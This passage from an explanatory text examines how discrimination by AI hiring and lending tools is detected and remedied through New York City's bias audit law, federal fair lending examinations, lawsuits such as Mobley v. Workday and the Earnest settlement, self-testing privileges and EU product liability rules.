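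Some audits contained almost no information about real applicants. The rules allow invented test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would show equal treatment for almost any tool. Readers often couldn't tell what an audit covered, since 62% did not identify the job. Employers may also pool their records with those of other customers of the same vendor. An employer can therefore post a reassuring average based on few of its own decisions, and pooling can hide gaps in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data.

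#### How an employer can stay out

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that interviews only the people the hiring tool shortlists therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the tool's recommendation and a recruiter's opinion equal weight doesn't. In both cases, the programmer, who knows most about the tool, has no duty under this law.

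Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they do not have to explain the decision. *Null Compliance* reports that of 26 employers that answered questions for the study, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or has no tool at all.

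An employer with a bad audit result has a further reason not to publish it. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city does not require employers to act on an audit, but that the data could support a disparate impact claim under state law. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Published results may therefore come disproportionately from tools that did well.

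The fines do little to change that calculation. They reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts separately, so *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. For an employer that saw a 1% chance of paying the maximum, not publishing would cost $5,475 on average. If publishing a low ratio raised its risk of losing a $1 million lawsuit by even one percentage point, publishing would cost $10,000 on average.

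Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing it. Nobody measured how well the recruiters who replaced the tools treated applicants, so it is unclear whether applicants benefited.

#### The city's own checks

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. It received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, the period that the New York State Comptroller audited, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Applicants would have had trouble complaining. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline, 75% of their calls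 never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting of results. The department has not confirmed them. The review started from companies that researchers had already identified as having published audits, so it could not catch an employer that had published nothing.

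Part of the trouble was that the city gave the job to an agency without the skills for it. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, use the city's technical experts and monitor whether companies renew their audits. It declined to set up a way to find violations without a complaint, to fully investigate the 17 violations the Comptroller had found, or to research why so few people complain. Their firm sells these audits and would benefit from stricter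 enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department's capacity grew in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In May, a council member proposed an AI oversight office within the department.

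These steps could make detection more likely, but employers still decide whether the law covers their tools. Another measure, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit rules.

### Inspections without a complaint

A bank examiner can look for discrimination even if no borrower has noticed any. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, along with some other lenders, including mortgage and private student loan companies. Other federal agencies examine smaller banks.

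In a fair lending examination, the examiners ask for the lender's policies, model documentation and records of individual applications. They compare approvals and prices across groups, estimating race from surnames and addresses where the lender has not recorded it. If they find a gap, the lender has to explain it, and the examiners can, without going to court, tell the lender to fix the problem. A regulator that has reason to believe a lender has a pattern of discrimination must by law refer the case to the Justice Department.

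In January 2025, the CFPB reported on its examinations of credit card lenders that used machine learning, in some cases with models that had more than 1,000 inputs. Examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants, then used open-source software to build alternative models. These appeared to narrow the gaps while predicting about as well as the lenders' own models. The bureau told the lenders to test their models and look for less discriminatory versions. A rejected applicant could not have done this analysis, because it required access to the model and every applicant's records.

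Employment law has no equivalent for a private company's hiring software. In most cases the EEOC can investigate only after a worker or one of its own commissioners files a charge. Commissioners file few charges, and a worker has to suspect discrimination first. The Labor Department used to review federal contractors' hiring for race and sex discrimination without waiting for a complaint, but President Trump revoked the executive order that authorized those reviews in January 2025.

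The evidence that inspections change behaviour comes mainly from lenders' staff, who told Black and colleagues that they worried more about examiners than about private lawsuits. The public can't easily check this because most examination findings are confidential. Outsiders can at least check a published audit for flaws, such as scores that came from a random number generator.

#### The 2026 change to the credit rules

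Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to recognise disparate impact. The bureau removed disparate impact from the rule in 2026 because it reads the Act as forbidding only disparate treatment. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact.

Examiners can still enter a bank, ask for its model, and object if it uses race or an input deliberately chosen as a substitute for race. But the federal credit rule no longer gives them grounds to object when an ordinary input, such as the applicant's college, produces a large, unnecessary and unintended gap between groups. Intent is hard to find in a model whose patterns were derived from 1,000 inputs, so the change removes the part of supervision most useful for machine learning.

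Congress did not change the Act, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. Lenders have a good argument that it does not. When the Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on that law's language about the effects of a decision, and the credit law has no matching phrase. Borrowers can point out that for decades regulators read the credit law to cover disparate impact. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, so the bureau's new view does not bind them. Lenders that followed the new rule could also invoke a provision that protects good-faith compliance with the bureau's regulations.

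Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, and some states forbid disparate impact in lending. A credit card applicant in a state without such a law has much less protection. Lenders may still keep testing, because a later administration could restore the rule and a court could reject the bureau's interpretation before then.

### Lawsuits and settlements

Applicants can sue without waiting for a regulator, and unlike an examiner, a court can award them damages. But they first need some reason to think that software treated them unfairly. In the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, the software rejected an applicant, but the company offered her an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. The EEOC alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup settled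 in 2023 for $365,000. Evidence of unfair treatment is usually harder to find, because few systems contain a rule that one extra application can expose.

#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of hiring systems, and was rejected each time. He sued Workday in February 2023. The company denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

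In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make it liable for discrimination even though it hired nobody. If courts accept the argument, an applicant could sue the programmer directly, without identifying and suing each employer that used her tool.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants over 40, who may choose to join. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that Mobley had plausibly described one common policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. Workday can ask the judge to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence.

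Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, while the California court hearing Mobley's case had rejected it in 2017. The judge sided with the applicants. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A month earlier, Workday had failed to remove the claims under California law.

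None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. More than three years after the case began, the parties were still arguing about which claims could proceed, and a higher court could still reject the age claim for applicants. The EEOC supported Mobley's early arguments, but President Trump ordered it in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. New York's bias audits do not cover age, so they would not have revealed the age discrimination Mobley alleges.

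#### Massachusetts and Earnest

A state attorney general can fault a company for failing to test its AI models for discrimination. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used an AI model in its lending decisions. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also had a rule that automatically turned down applicants without at least a green card.

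Under the settlement, Earnest must adopt written policies, test its models and report to the attorney general. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case does not establish a general duty to test, but it shows what a state can obtain under its own consumer and lending laws while federal regulators are retreating. The attorney general could also demand records that a rejected student would never have seen.

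### When a fairness test becomes evidence

A fairness test can help either side at each of the three stages of a disparate impact case: proving a gap in outcomes between groups, justifying the practice, and looking for a less discriminatory alternative.

If an employer in such a case had used the programmer's tool, a large, recent test with a ratio close to 1.00 would help the defence at the first stage. If the test found a gap, evidence that the tool predicts job performance would help at the second stage. At the third, her list of the versions she tried would show that she had searched for a better one, which would help if she had released that version.

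The same list would be damaging if she had kept version 1 after finding version 2, which was one point less accurate but had a much smaller gap. It would give the applicants their less discriminatory alternative and proof that she knew about it. A vendor that never searched for alternatives would have no such list, so its lawyers might advise it not to search.

Avoiding tests is less safe than it sounds, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending it or knowing about it, and the applicants' expert can calculate the ratio from the employer's records once the court orders their release. Some laws also count a failure to test against the company. Under California's employment regulations on automated systems, in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing or the lack of it is relevant to a claim or defence, as are the quality of the test and the company's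 response to the result. Connecticut's new law similarly lets a court consider testing.

Companies can reduce the danger by testing through a lawyer. DLA Piper suggests reviewing existing bias audits under legal privilege, so that the other side normally cannot obtain the review. The privilege covers the lawyer's communications but not the underlying applicant data, and a company that relies on the review in its defence will usually have to disclose it. This arrangement suits a large firm better than the programmer, who would have to pay a lawyer to supervise calculations she could do herself.

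#### Protecting people who test

American credit law already gives lenders a narrow privilege for the results of self-tests. It applies if the test was designed to check compliance and the lender takes appropriate corrective action when it finds a likely violation. The test must also create information that the lender could not get from its loan files. Sending two testers posing as borrowers to a branch qualifies, but a statistical analysis of past applications does not, so the privilege does not cover most of the testing that matters for a scoring model.

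Legislators could extend the privilege to statistical tests and to employment. A broader safe harbour would shield a company from some liability if it tested its product and published the results. *Null Compliance* observes that no federal body had offered one for audits under a local law, so employers had to choose between defying the city's demand for publication and risking a federal claim.

Giving audited employers a complete safe harbour would be a mistake while audits are as weak as New York's. An employer could pool its data across jobs, publish a favourable average and become immune from a lawsuit over the one job in which it rejected most Black applicants. Applicants would lose their only remedy, and few of them would read the table of audit results they got in return.

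Environmental law suggests a better approach. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules. A similar policy for hiring tools could stop a regulator from fining the programmer for a gap that she found, reported and repaired on time. She would lose this protection if she found the gap and kept selling the tool. Rejected applicants could still sue using their own records.

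### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses.

The directive will do little for a rejected job applicant. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its explanatory text, neither discrimination nor purely financial loss creates liability by itself. An applicant could in theory claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but would have to prove that a defect in the tool's safety had caused it.

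Unequal performance can lead to liability when it injures someone. If melanoma software misses a cancer on dark skin and treatment starts too late, the patient may have a claim against the manufacturer. A fairness test that had revealed the problem before release would be important evidence.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away the melanoma program would normally not be covered, but a company that builds the code into a commercial product would be liable for that product. Software that costs nothing can still be commercial, for example if the supplier receives users' personal data in exchange and uses it for its own business.

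Rejected applicants in the EU therefore have to rely on discrimination law. It shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but the evidence for those facts is usually in the employer's files. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made such evidence easier to obtain, but withdrew it in 2025.

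### Which route would find the hiring tool's gap

| Route | What it catches | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published audits | Low selection rates by race or sex at employers that accept the law covers them | Silent employers, errors about suitable people, other protected groups | Duties on vendors, a public register, and staff who look for missing audits |
| Inspections | Gaps that customers cannot see, and better versions of a model | Firms outside the regulator's reach, and any harm it has stopped looking for | Access to models and records, statisticians, and a secure legal mandate |
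| Lawsuits | Harm to any group the law protects, including harm a regulator ignores | Harm that nobody suspects, or that happens while the case drags on | A first clue, access to records, and money for lawyers and experts |

Suppose the programmer had ignored her panel and sold the version that failed its pilot to an employer in New York. If the employer commissioned an audit and posted it, the audit would show a ratio of 0.75. An inspector with authority over the programmer could ask for the pilot results and see that the tool missed suitable people more often in group B. A rejected applicant would know only that one application had failed, and would probably never sue unless an audit or an inspection had made the gap public.

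The employer has the most reason to withhold the audit in this case. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. If vendors also had to file, the agency could check the programmer's customer list against the published audits and ask each employer without one why it had none.
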